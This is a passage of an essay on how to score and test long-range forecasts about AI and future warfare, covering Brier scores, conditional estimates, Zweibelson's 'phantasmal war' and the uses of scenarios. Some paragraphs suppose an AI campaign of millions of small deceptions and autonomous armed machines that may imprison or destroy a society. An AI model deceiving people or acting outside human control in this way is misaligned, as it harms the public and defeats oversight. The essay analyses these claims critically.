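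Believers and sceptics may also disagree about what a result means. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests that people can put their own probabilities into someone else's breakdown of a problem, but warns that people who disagree often see the world differently to begin with. Forecasters should therefore write down the second column of the table before the results arrive. Otherwise, a believer whose indicator fails can decide afterwards that it never mattered.

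### Keeping score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave the 2040 forecast a 95 per cent chance would score 0.95² = 0.9025 if it failed, and someone who gave it 60 per cent would score 0.6² = 0.36. If it came true, their scores would be 0.0025 and 0.16.

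Squaring the errors discourages exaggeration. A writer who believes that something has a 70 per cent chance of happening has an expected score of 0.21 if he says so. If he says 95 per cent to sound more decisive, his expected score worsens to about 0.27.

A single event is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose the true chance of an event is 60 per cent. Someone who says 95 per cent will get a better score than someone who says 60 per cent six times out of ten, even though 60 per cent is exactly right. Over 20 independent events of the same kind, the overconfident forecaster would have the better total score only about one time in twenty. The 2040 forecast will produce only one result, which could count heavily against a confident forecaster but couldn't prove that a cautious one was skilful. If the predicted event doesn't happen, a forecast of 3.6 per cent will score 0.001 and one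 of 9 per cent will score 0.008, a difference too small to mean anything.

Dividing the forecast into steps adds fewer scorable results than it seems to. The forecaster's 30 per cent estimate for a mostly digital war applies only if the other three claims all come true, and by her own figures there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them won't. If that happens, nobody can score the 30 per cent estimate. She should therefore also give each claim a probability that doesn't depend on the others.

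Short-range questions produce enough results within a few years to show whether someone's 70 per cent forecasts come true about 70 per cent of the time. The experts whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted ranked checking partly unresolved forecasts among the field's highest priorities. But skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to longer periods. A forecaster who always predicts that current trends will continue could do very well until 2030 and then miss a turning point in 2034. Even the superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal standard in mathematics much later than it did. Short-range tournaments also favour questions with quick, clear answers, and the hardest parts of the 2040 forecast, such as whether people understand a machine, have no quick or clear answers.

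### Claims that no evidence could contradict

Adding a probability to a claim doesn't make it testable. Nobody could judge Dear's forecast of more technological progress by 2035 than in all of history, because progress has no unit of measurement. He also gives a 55 per cent chance that developed countries will depend less on developing ones than they did in 2024. A forecaster could make that claim testable by restating it as a share of imports.

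Zweibelson's idea of "phantasmal war" is much harder to make testable. He suggests that future wars between machines might be undetectable to people, or so unfamiliar that people would not recognize them as wars. A society might not know whether advanced machines were protecting it, imprisoning it or about to destroy it. His one dated prediction is that the change to this kind of war will occur in the twenty-first century. But if people can't detect such a war, a year that seems peaceful is equally likely whether he is right or wrong. By Bayes' rule, observing one should not change anyone's belief in his prediction.

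Weaker versions of the idea are testable, because a forecast about an event hidden from most people can still have a resolution criterion if some investigator could find the event. In Zweibelson's main example, armed spacecraft with no human control pass behind the Moon, out of contact with Earth, and only debris comes out. The operators would not know who fired first, but they would know that something had happened. The loss of contact is also partly a choice, because China has used relay satellites to communicate with the far side of the Moon since 2018. An AI campaign of millions of small deceptions might escape the public's notice but still leave traces in network records.

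Zweibelson's defence is that he is mainly trying to make officers question beliefs about war that they have absorbed from their training, not to predict. He calls his argument provocative and a conjecture, and admits that even speculating about such a war may be paradoxical. His aim is reasonable, and the Moon example raises the practical question of whose account two governments would believe if the only surviving witness were one side's machine. Readers can judge a provocation by whether it leads to useful questions like this one, but they can't also cite it as evidence that such wars are coming or use its dates to justify a budget.

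### What scenarios are for

A scenario describes one way events might unfold, whereas a forecast estimates how likely something is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore class scenario analysis as an auxiliary technique, separate from statistical and judgemental forecasting. People easily confuse the two because added detail makes a story more convincing, even though it also makes the story less likely to come true exactly as told. Carlsmith doubted his own argument for this reason. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of that type are generally wrong.

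An improbable scenario can still be useful. Dear includes events he gives only a 35 to 50 per cent chance, because armed forces may need to prepare for them. Scenarios can also be a starting point for forecasts. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, ran a workshop that began with four possible states of the world in 2030. The organizers combined these with probability forecasts from professional forecasters and subject experts to find the actions most likely to lead to a good future.

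A military planner could do the same with the spacecraft behind the Moon, comparing that scenario with one in which people still control every shot and another in which governments ban armed spacecraft, then looking for measures that help in all three. One might be a tamper-proof recorder on every military spacecraft, since its records could be used to settle a dispute over an automated battle, a human operator's mistake or a suspected breach of the ban.
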